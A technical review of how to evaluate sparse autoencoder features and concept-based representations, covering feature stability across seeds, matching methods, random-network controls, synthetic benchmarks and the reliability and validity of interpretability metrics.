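A feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have coherent top images and an accurate description, yet be missing from a second SAE trained on the same data. Its existence then depends partly on the random numbers that training started from. The word "stability" covers three different checks on this kind of dependence:

- **Across seeds.** Do the same concepts appear after retraining from another random seed, the number that sets the starting weights?
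- **Under perturbation.** Does the representation stay the same after small changes to the data?
- **Across models.** Do the same concepts appear in a network with different training?

A metric's value can also change when someone recomputes it on one fixed model, but that is a property of the metric.

### Matching features between two runs

Since SAE features have no fixed order, the evaluator has to match them between runs.

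1. Train several SAEs with the same data and settings but different seeds. Keep the order of the data fixed too, so that only the starting weights differ.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in run A and every one in run B.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every combination.
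4. Report the mean similarity of the matched pairs and the share above a threshold, usually 0.7.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random directions in place of run B to get the chance level.

Suppose each run has three features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A greedy method takes the highest entry, removes its row and column, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.20. The mean is 0.62, and A2 appears to exist only in run A. The optimal matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Its mean is 0.80, and all three pairs exceed 0.7.

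Some researchers skip the matching and take each feature's highest similarity to any feature in the other run, which gives a mean of 0.82 here but uses B1 twice. If run A contained ten copies of a feature and run B only one, all ten would count as reproduced. In practice the choice may matter little. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same share of recurring features with both methods.

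A stricter criterion matches features twice, once by their decoder directions, which determine what a feature adds to the reconstruction, and once by their encoder directions, which determine when it activates. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that meet this criterion, along with the mean highest similarity and the share above 0.7, which makes its results easier to compare with other papers. However, the paper ignores the sign of the cosine similarity. It is safer to keep the sign, because SAE activations are never negative, so two opposite directions are different features.

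The chance level depends on the size of the dictionary. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, but the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches about 0.15. Shuffling the matched pairs would give a baseline near zero, which is too low because the mean being tested is taken over the best matches.

### How many SAE features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the two shared fewer than half of their features. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied that SAEs can be highly consistent and that researchers should report consistency as a standard criterion. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs to estimate how often each feature reappears.

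| Study | Model | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared by the strict criterion |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% shared by the strict criterion |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean similarity of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% reappear in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |

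The 0.80 is a mean similarity and the 42% is a share of features, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, about 83% of the matched pairs in Song and colleagues' SAEs had a similarity above 0.58, which suggests much better agreement. Their dictionary was half as large, they matched only decoder directions, and they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training.

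Features that activate more often are more consistent across training runs. In Song and colleagues' data, features active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700. In the same study, a language model rated from 1 to 10 how alike the descriptions of matched features were. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, so a similarity of 0.5 is poor evidence that two features have the same meaning, even though it is far above chance.

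The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found the highest consistency in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, and in a close variant. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with ReLU SAEs, which penalise total activation. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1% of the ReLU features were unstable, but those SAEs reproduced less of the network's activations (83–86% of the variance, against 89% for the main TopK setting). The studies may conflict because Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many rarely active features, which lowered its mean consistency.

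Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to consistency. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the strict share was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the reference. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features, so it is evidently much easier for them to agree on the nearest partner than for the SAE to recover the same feature.

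Some features remain unstable even with more training. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

An evaluator should check that the seeds differed before trusting a high overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs may also have shared a seed. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the seed was shared, their percentages measure only the effect of the data and would probably be lower with new seeds.

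### Artefacts, or a sample of real features?

Low overlap has two common interpretations. The features that fail to recur may be artefacts of one training run, or the network may contain more real features than an SAE can hold, with each run finding a different selection.

The sampling explanation fits the data only if some features are much more likely to be learned than others. Suppose instead that every run draws its features from a large pool, with an equal chance for each. If two runs share 42% of their features, a feature found in one run has a 0.58 chance of being absent from any other run, and a 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3% chance of being absent from eight others. Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs and found that about 35% of features occurred in only one. The chances were also unequal in the 96 GPT-2 runs, where many features recurred nearly every time and a smaller group, the one in dispute,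 almost never did.

Some features without a counterpart look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (a detection score of 0.865). But Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Descriptions of those features could also score highly, even though the share of stable features fell sharply. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

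Two other results support the artefact explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss, but did worse when a classifier combined five features to detect a known attribute. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features barely harmed reconstruction or next-word prediction, even though they switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

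Experiments on synthetic data show that features can also differ between runs when they are real. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80 known features. The learned features matched the true ones with a mean similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several learned directions could represent the same true feature almost equally well.

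*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) raises another possibility, that a concept occupies a curved surface which SAEs can divide up in several valid ways. For example, the hues of the colour wheel form a circle. One run might place three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature's closest match in the other run is 60° away, a similarity of 0.5, so no pair passes the 0.7 threshold even though both sets describe the same circle.

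Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run lay largely in the same subspace as those of other runs. However, that subspace effectively filled around 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. Their synthetic test gives clearer evidence. In it, features with their own directions almost always recurred, while those confined to a shared plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

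Anyone who wants to monitor or edit a particular feature should therefore report how many runs contain it. Barez and colleagues recommend publishing stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and describing SAE features as one valid decomposition among several.

### Do matched features do the same thing?

Two features can point in the same direction but activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features by their effects. Li removed a feature from an image encoder's activations and recorded the change in the output, δ, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed to get δ′. The pair passes if

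Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums cover all test images. This allows the difference between the two changes to be at most half the size of the original change.

| Encoder and layer | Features | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, so even 12% is well above chance. But a similarity threshold of 0.7 was too lenient. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. The SAEs for that layer were not very sparse, with 552 active features per image patch, so this failure rate may not be typical.

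A cheaper version of the test compares what the two features add to the layer itself. The error is then

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ the similarity of the activations across patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, r = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the error is 0.86, a clear failure despite the nearly identical directions. With ρ = 0.95 it is 0.20, a pass. On the first set of test images, this check wrongly predicted the full test's outcome for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting.

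### Whether relations between concepts survive

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model need no matching, but an evaluator can still ask whether they keep the same relations to one another. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, represent each concept by one vector. For a concept embedding model (CEM), this is the average embedding over images that show the concept. They then list each concept's t nearest neighbours, usually three, and measure how far two sets of vectors agree:

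overlap = average over concepts of (number of shared neighbours / t)

If the nearest concepts to "white wings" are "white belly", "white tail" and "white head" in one run, and "white belly", "white tail" and "black beak" in another, the overlap is 2/3. Raman and colleagues use it in four metrics:

- **Stability** is the overlap between training runs with different seeds.
- **Robustness** is the overlap between vectors from the original dataset and from a slightly altered copy, with noise added to the images and 1% of the concept labels flipped.
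- **Responsiveness** is 1 minus the overlap after replacing the images and labels with random values.
- **Faithfulness** is the overlap with neighbours computed from how the presence of each concept affects a separate model's class predictions.

Responsiveness means little on its own, because vectors that change at random between runs get a nearly perfect score.

The table includes two comparison methods. TCAV finds a direction for each concept in an ordinary classifier, and Concept2Vec learns vectors based on which labels occur together. The last row uses the labels themselves as vectors, so its stability is automatically perfect.

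| Vectors | CUB stability | CUB robustness | CUB faithfulness | dSprites stability | dSprites faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Labels | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With 112 concepts, two random lists of three neighbours overlap by 3/111 on average, or about 0.03, so the CEM's stability and robustness on the CUB bird photographs are at chance level. Its "white wings" vectors may still represent white wings. A CEM computes each concept's vectors with separate layers, and its training doesn't require related concepts to lie close together, so the distances between them may be arbitrary.

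Those distances can affect task accuracy if someone relies on them. Raman and colleagues used neighbouring concepts to fill in values that an expert had not yet corrected. This improved task accuracy on CUB when the neighbours came from the labels, but lowered it by up to 10% when they came from TCAV or the CEM.

They also compared robustness with the oracle impurity score, which measures excess information about other concepts. On most datasets, the more robust vectors were also purer. But the comparison covers only CEM vectors and the labels, and labels are pure by definition, so it gives little evidence about whether robustness predicts impurity among trained models.

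### Comparing concepts between networks

Different networks have different internal spaces, so cosine similarity between their directions is meaningless. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) instead compares which image patches belong to each concept. It studies four vision transformers that have the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from class labels, CLIP from image captions, and DINO and MAE from images alone.

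For each layer, they cluster the patches' activations and treat each cluster as a concept. Every patch gets a membership score between 0 and 1 for each concept. If patch i has membership Pᵢ in a concept of one network and Qᵢ in a concept of another, the distance between the concepts is

d = average over pairs of patches of | |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| − |Qᵢ − Qⱼ| |

Suppose three patches have memberships of 1, 1 and 0 in the first concept and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the second. The differences between patches are 0, 1 and 1 for the first concept and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for the second, so d = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

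Vielhaben and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the concepts in layer 6 of DINO and MAE. The two networks had closely matching concepts for blur and zebra stripes, but some concepts for vertical or fog-like textures had no good match. Averaged over all concepts, early layers were more alike than late ones, and DINO and MAE resembled each other more than they resembled the other two networks.

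A low distance should also be compared with the distance expected by chance. If two concepts each cover 1% of the patches and never occur on the same patch, d is still only about 0.04. Shuffling the patches of one network would show what distance to expect from unrelated concepts of the same size. The formula also gives a distance of 0 between a concept and its exact opposite, because it uses only differences in membership between patches. Correlating the memberships would reveal such opposites.

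The method used to discover concepts also adds variation. When Vielhaben and colleagues repeated the clustering on the same network with a different initialisation, the two results had an alignment of only about 0.84 in the late layers of most models. An alignment of 0.80 between two networks would therefore be almost as high as the alignment between two analyses of the same network.

### When the same error recurs

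A representation can be perfectly stable across training runs and still be wrong. The CEM's vectors on dSprites had a stability of 0.71 but a faithfulness of only 0.27, so most of the relations it reproduced did not matter for the task. Absorption can also recur across runs because it lowers the training loss, so several runs may all produce a "white wings" feature that does not activate on gulls.

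Stability across training runs can be a weaker guide to correctness than results on synthetic data suggest. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed on their feature directions and how well they recovered the true ones. The data were sums of a few independently chosen features, as an SAE assumes. Real data also contain shortcuts. Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model, trained on species-level labels, often located body concepts on the bird's head. The shortcut is in the labels, so retraining with a new seed would probably lead to the same mistake. To expose it, the evaluator has to change the data, for instance by retraining with per-image labels.

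## Testing the metrics themselves

Retraining shows whether a concept comes back, but not whether the metric used to evaluate it was sound. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. They require a measure to be reliable, meaning it gives the same result when repeated, and valid, meaning it measures the property it is named after.

### Six tests

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that disqualifies the metric |
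|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeatability | Recomputes the score on one fixed model with new seeds and new data samples | Scores vary as much as the differences between the models under comparison |
| 2. Clean case | Scores a representation built without the defect | A defect score clearly above zero, or a quality score below that of flawed representations |
| 3. Known difference | Scores two cases, one of them built to be worse | The same score for both, or the wrong order |
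| 4. Empty control | Scores noise or an untrained network | A score close to that of trained models |
| 5. Agreement | Correlates the metric with others | No better agreement with metrics of the same property than with metrics of other properties |
| 6. Prediction | Compares scores with an outcome the metric does not use, such as human judgement or intervention results | No correlation, or one that vanishes on a new dataset |

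The order of the tests matters because failing an early one makes the later results hard to interpret. A score that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything, so a weak correlation with human ratings would be little evidence about what the score measures.

The metrics described so far fail different tests. The oracle impurity score (OIS) distinguished the hand-built pure and impure encodings but was well above zero for leak-free hard concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The mutual information gap gave the pure encoding the correct score but gave the impure one the same score. The concept alignment score (CAS) failed the empty control on the CUB bird photographs, where a network trained without concepts scored higher than two CBMs.

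An evaluator can fix some failures by subtracting a known chance level or averaging several runs, and then test the corrected score again. No such fix exists for a score that puts two known cases in the wrong order.

### A reliability and validity study of 14 measures

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied measurement theory to 14 measures of concepts in language models. Seven concern faithfulness, meaning how much a concept affects the network's output. Some of these remove the concept. If h is the internal state and v the concept's direction, ablation (ABL) replaces h with

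h − (v · h / v · v) v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Gradient measures (GRAD) instead add a tiny amount of v and record how fast the output changes. The output can be the loss, the whole distribution over next tokens, the score of the correct token, or the score of the predicted token. One of the eight combinations of method and output was too slow to compute.

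The other seven measure readability. LLM-Score is the simulation score described earlier, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rest measure how similar the tokens that activate a concept (IN), or the tokens it makes more likely (OUT), are to each other. UCI and UMass count how often words occur together, while EmbDist and EmbCos compare word vectors by distance and by cosine similarity.

Li and colleagues took 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They ran two reliability checks, each with a pass mark of 0.9. In the test-retest check, they computed each measure twice and correlated the results across concepts. For subset consistency, they split the text into ten batches of 256 sentences and computed Cronbach's alpha:

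α = J/(J − 1) · (1 − ΣVⱼ / V)

Here J is the number of batches, Vⱼ is the variance of the concepts' scores in batch j, and V is the variance of the concepts' scores summed over all batches.

| Dropped measure | Check it failed | Likely reason, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score | Test-retest | The language model samples its answers at random |
| GRAD-Loss | Subset consistency | Training ties the gradient to the loss |
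| IN-UCI and IN-UMass | Subset consistency | Concepts respond to very varied word sequences |

The pass mark for consistency is easier to reach with more text. If all batches have the same variance and every pair correlates at r, then α = 10r/(1 + 9r) for ten batches, and α reaches 0.9 when r is about 0.47. With 20 batches, an r of about 0.31 is enough. The last three measures might therefore pass on a larger sample.

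To check the validity of the automatic scores, three people rated the readability of each concept's inputs and outputs from 1 to 5. Their rankings agreed well, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaging 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. The table shows how strongly the automatic scores correlated with these ratings.

| Measure | Ratings of inputs | Ratings of outputs |
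|---|---|---|
| LLM-Score (dropped) | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| IN-EmbCos | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| IN-EmbDist | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OUT-EmbCos | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| OUT-EmbDist | 0.16 | 0.73 |

LLM-Score agreed with human judgments about as well as IN-EmbCos, the best of the remaining input measures. IN-EmbDist had an alpha of 0.98 but barely agreed with human judgments. A strict reliability threshold can therefore discard a noisy measure that agrees with people while keeping a precise one that doesn't. Averaging repeated runs would have reduced the noise in LLM-Score, but this was expensive at about $1 per concept. Li and colleagues recommend the two EmbCos measures as cheap substitutes for large-scale human evaluation.

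The correlations may overstate how well every measure works. Half the concepts were neurons and half were SAE features, so a score that only separated the two groups would correlate with the ratings if people preferred SAE features. The word vectors also came from the language model under study, so the EmbCos measures partly evaluate the model using its own representation of word similarity.

For the fifth test, Li and colleagues correlated the ten remaining measures with one another. The faithfulness measures had an average τ of about 0.5 among themselves and at most 0.30 with the readability measures. However, the change in loss after ablation correlated less with one gradient measure of faithfulness (0.13) than with IN-EmbCos, a readability measure (0.27), so ablation loss and that gradient measure probably do not capture the same property. The two EmbCos measures were almost unrelated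 (0.06), so a concept with readable inputs need not have readable outputs.

### Repeatability of newer scores

The closest successor to this study is Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench, which found automated interpretability highly repeatable. LLM-Score was less repeatable, although it also uses a language model to predict activations from a description. Averaging can explain the difference. Li and colleagues tested scores for single concepts, while SAEBench averages scores over 1,000 features, which divides independent errors by about 32. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002, which would correspond to an error of roughly 0.06 per feature. The average for an SAE is therefore more reliable than the score of any one feature in it.

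More runs also make smaller differences detectable. With three runs per SAE instead of one, Chanin's formula lowers the smallest reliable difference from 3.93 standard deviations to 2.27. (The paper's text puts it at about 1.6, apparently a slip.)

Chanin's results on agreement between the metrics are less encouraging. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for four similar ones. Even within sparse probing, the rankings with one feature and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

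### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the empty control on description scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each:

- the network as it was before training;
- a network with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
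- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept.

As a further control, they gave a trained network a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent input. They scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether highlighted words fit the description.

In the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random networks' scores was wider in the smallest models.

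One feature from an untrained network suggests why. It responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for individual words. A description that names the word then predicts the activations well. The feature is real, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned.

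Heap and colleagues could still tell the trained networks from the random ones by measuring how a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If all of it falls on "trainers", the entropy is 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over "coach", "tutor", "mentor" and "teacher", the entropy is 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth. In the random ones, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the control had it too. The trained network's distinctive features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

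Heap and colleagues stress that these results do not imply that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, and they cite earlier experiments in which trained and random networks differed clearly. Bricken and colleagues separated trained from random one-layer transformers by description scores in 2023, and Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Trained and random networks may be unusually hard to tell apart on language because a single word already means something, whereas a chess concept such as a fork depends on several pieces.

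### Random features in a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomizes parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In another, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder directions stay fixed. Everything else trains normally. The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. RAVEL is the fact-editing test from SAEBench.

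| SAE | Variance reproduced | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The nearly fixed decoder also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE.

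The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close in every column. Across 30 comparisons per metric on two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing with one feature and 20 for RAVEL. Still, the gaps are uncomfortably small. On probing, where guessing would score 0.5, the SAE with a fixed random decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's one-feature advantage over guessing.

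The nearly fixed decoder can still partly align with real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can reach 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas a random direction in this space would typically reach only about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to the starting value to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31. Scores then fell only slightly, to 0.637 for one-feature probing and 0.681 for RAVEL, so the decoder's remaining freedom to align with features explains little of the result.

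A defender of SAEs might also argue that SAEs represent concepts with groups of features, not single ones. Probing with five features partly tests this. The trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%, which supports the argument only modestly. Researchers also usually name and edit features one at a time.

Chanin later used harsher controls. One was an untrained SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. Another was a trained SAE with shuffled decoder directions, so each feature still activated on the right inputs but added a different feature's direction to the reconstruction. SCR is SAEBench's score for spurious correlation removal.

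| SAE | Automated interpretability | Probing, five features | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Fully random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse on every metric, so description scores can detect some kinds of randomness. But a probing score of 0.744 looks respectable without the control for comparison. The first two metrics did not detect the shuffle because they never use the decoder. They can support a claim that a feature detects something, but not that adding or removing the feature's direction will change that thing.

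A high description score is therefore evidence of learning only when other tests support it. An evaluator can look for accurately described features that span many tokens, or check whether features recur across seeds, a test that distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments.

### Benchmarks with planted features

None of these controls provides a known correct answer to compare against, so researchers build artificial activations from features they have chosen. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest such benchmark for SAEs. It has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are active at a time. Some features are active much more often than others. Two-thirds belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together, as with "dog" and "bird"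 under "animal".

The SAEs get only 4,096 features, on the assumption that a real language model also has more features than an SAE can hold. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between SAE directions and the planted directions they are paired with. An F1 score measures whether each SAE feature activates at the right times.

The best F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE, whereas classifiers trained on the planted labels averaged 0.974. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one after another, reproduced the most variance but recovered features poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery on simpler data with 3,200 equally frequent features. Three of its four SAE designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of those three found only 3. Reconstruction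 quality therefore fails the third test on both benchmarks.

Chanin used the larger benchmark to test other metrics on 35 SAEs of five designs. The table shows how each metric's scores correlated with recovery. The last column is a control that uses only planted features too rare to be among the 4,096 that the SAEs have room for, so a good metric should show no positive correlation there.

| Metric | Learnable features | Control features |
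|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 10 features | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 | not possible |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 | not possible |

(The sparse probing row is for attributes that combine two or three planted features.)

Sparse probing does best, but its scores saturate near the maximum. On single planted features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR failed a simpler check, in which Chanin built a perfect SAE directly from the planted features. SCR with 10 features ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

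Planted concepts are also suitable for testing the no-mixing condition of Marconato and colleagues, since the evaluator can change them one at a time. EMPIDA, a measure they describe for this, averages the largest shift that changing the other concepts can cause in a dimension's distribution.

### How far planted results transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to real language models because the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in them. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and supervised classifiers beat both kinds of SAE. The match is encouraging, although the designers knew of these patterns when they built the benchmark. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly real features correlate. Real concepts also may not be linear directions.

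The makeup of the artificial data can strongly affect the results. SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the benchmark, which had rarer, more frequent or more variable features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of features when all were equally frequent but 43% when frequencies varied.

Failure on planted data is more informative than success. An SAE that can't recover features that are straight directions is unlikely to recover those in a language model, which may not be. The same is true of metrics, except that a metric may fail because the artificial task is a poor copy of the real one. Evidence from real language models can settle whether that is the reason. When Chanin tracked SAEs training on Gemma-2-2B, the versions of SCR and TPP that switch off 500 features gave worse scores as training went on,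 so their poor results are not limited to synthetic data.

### InterVench and human matching

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) judges concepts partly by the effects of intervening on them. Its benchmark, InterVench, adapts SAEBench's reconstruction and intervention tests to embeddings in general. One group of scores measures how well an SAE's directions describe and control the original space, for instance by building classifiers from a few of them. The other group evaluates the concept activations themselves as a representation. A single extraction score summarises both groups.

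InterVenchA extends this to pairs of models. It scores translation (how well one model's concepts can reproduce the other's internal state) and concept consistency (whether the same concept plays the same role in both). The alignment score is the mean of the two. Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for one did not reliably produce the other, so evaluators should report the two scores separately.

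They also ran the sixth test, in which participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model and chose which of two sets of images came from its counterpart in another. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for concepts with high alignment scores as for concepts from SAEs trained without alignment, and 1.50 times as high as for concepts with good extraction but low alignment scores. If participants had been right half the time for the SAEs trained without alignment, they would have been right about 73% of the time for well-aligned concepts and 65% for poorly aligned ones.

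The study supports the alignment score but not the extraction score, which was high in both aligned groups. InterVench takes its approach from SAEBench, where two intervention metrics failed basic checks. Anyone adopting InterVench should first check that its results are repeatable and test it on a clean case.

### The main metrics against the six tests

The table combines these results with those from the earlier sections. "Mixed" means partial or conflicting evidence. "Not tried" means only that no result is known, since someone may have run the test without publicising it.

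| Metric | Repeatability | Clean case | Known difference | Empty control | Agreement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Passed: fixed formula | Passed: correct labels score 100% | Failed: misses leakage | Failed: always "no" can score 90% | Mixed: AUC can reverse the order | Failed: equal scores, different intervention results |
| CAS | Not tried | Passed: perfect clusters score 1 | Not tried | Failed: noise scores about 0.49 | Mixed: silhouettes favour other models | Mixed: one probe experiment |
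| OIS | Failed: varies between computations | Failed: above zero for hard CBMs | Passed: 5% against 23% | Failed: noise scores 0.71 with two concepts | Mixed: niche score missed one difference | Mixed: 0.44 on CUB, −0.06 on skin images |
| Leakage scores (CTL, ICL) | Not tried | Passed: zero for accurate hard CBMs | Not tried | Passed: noise scores zero | Mixed: conditional leakage can differ | Passed: 0.41 to 0.72 on two datasets |
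| Concept integrity score | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed: behavioural tests conflict |
| Absorption rate | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed: effect on output is part of the definition |
| Monosemanticity score | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed: usually above 0.75 with a similar score | Passed: people agree on 79% of pairs |
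| C² score | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed: subtracts random regions | Not tried | Passed: small user study |
| Automated interpretability | Passed: for averages | Not tried | Failed: misses shuffled decoder | Failed: random networks can score alike | Not tried | Passed: 0.70 with raters, older version |
| Sparse probing | Passed: very little noise | Mixed: flawed SAEs reach 0.99 | Mixed: tracks recovery, misses shuffled decoder | Mixed: random SAE scores 0.74 | Failed: versions conflict | Not tried |
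| SCR | Mixed: moderate noise | Failed: ranks a perfect SAE too low | Failed: can fall during training | Passed: random SAE scores zero | Failed: versions conflict | Not tried |
| Matching across seeds | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Passed: fewer stable features in a random GPT-2 | Not tried | Mixed: close matches can act differently |
| InterVenchA alignment score | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed: its two halves diverge | Passed: people match aligned concepts better |
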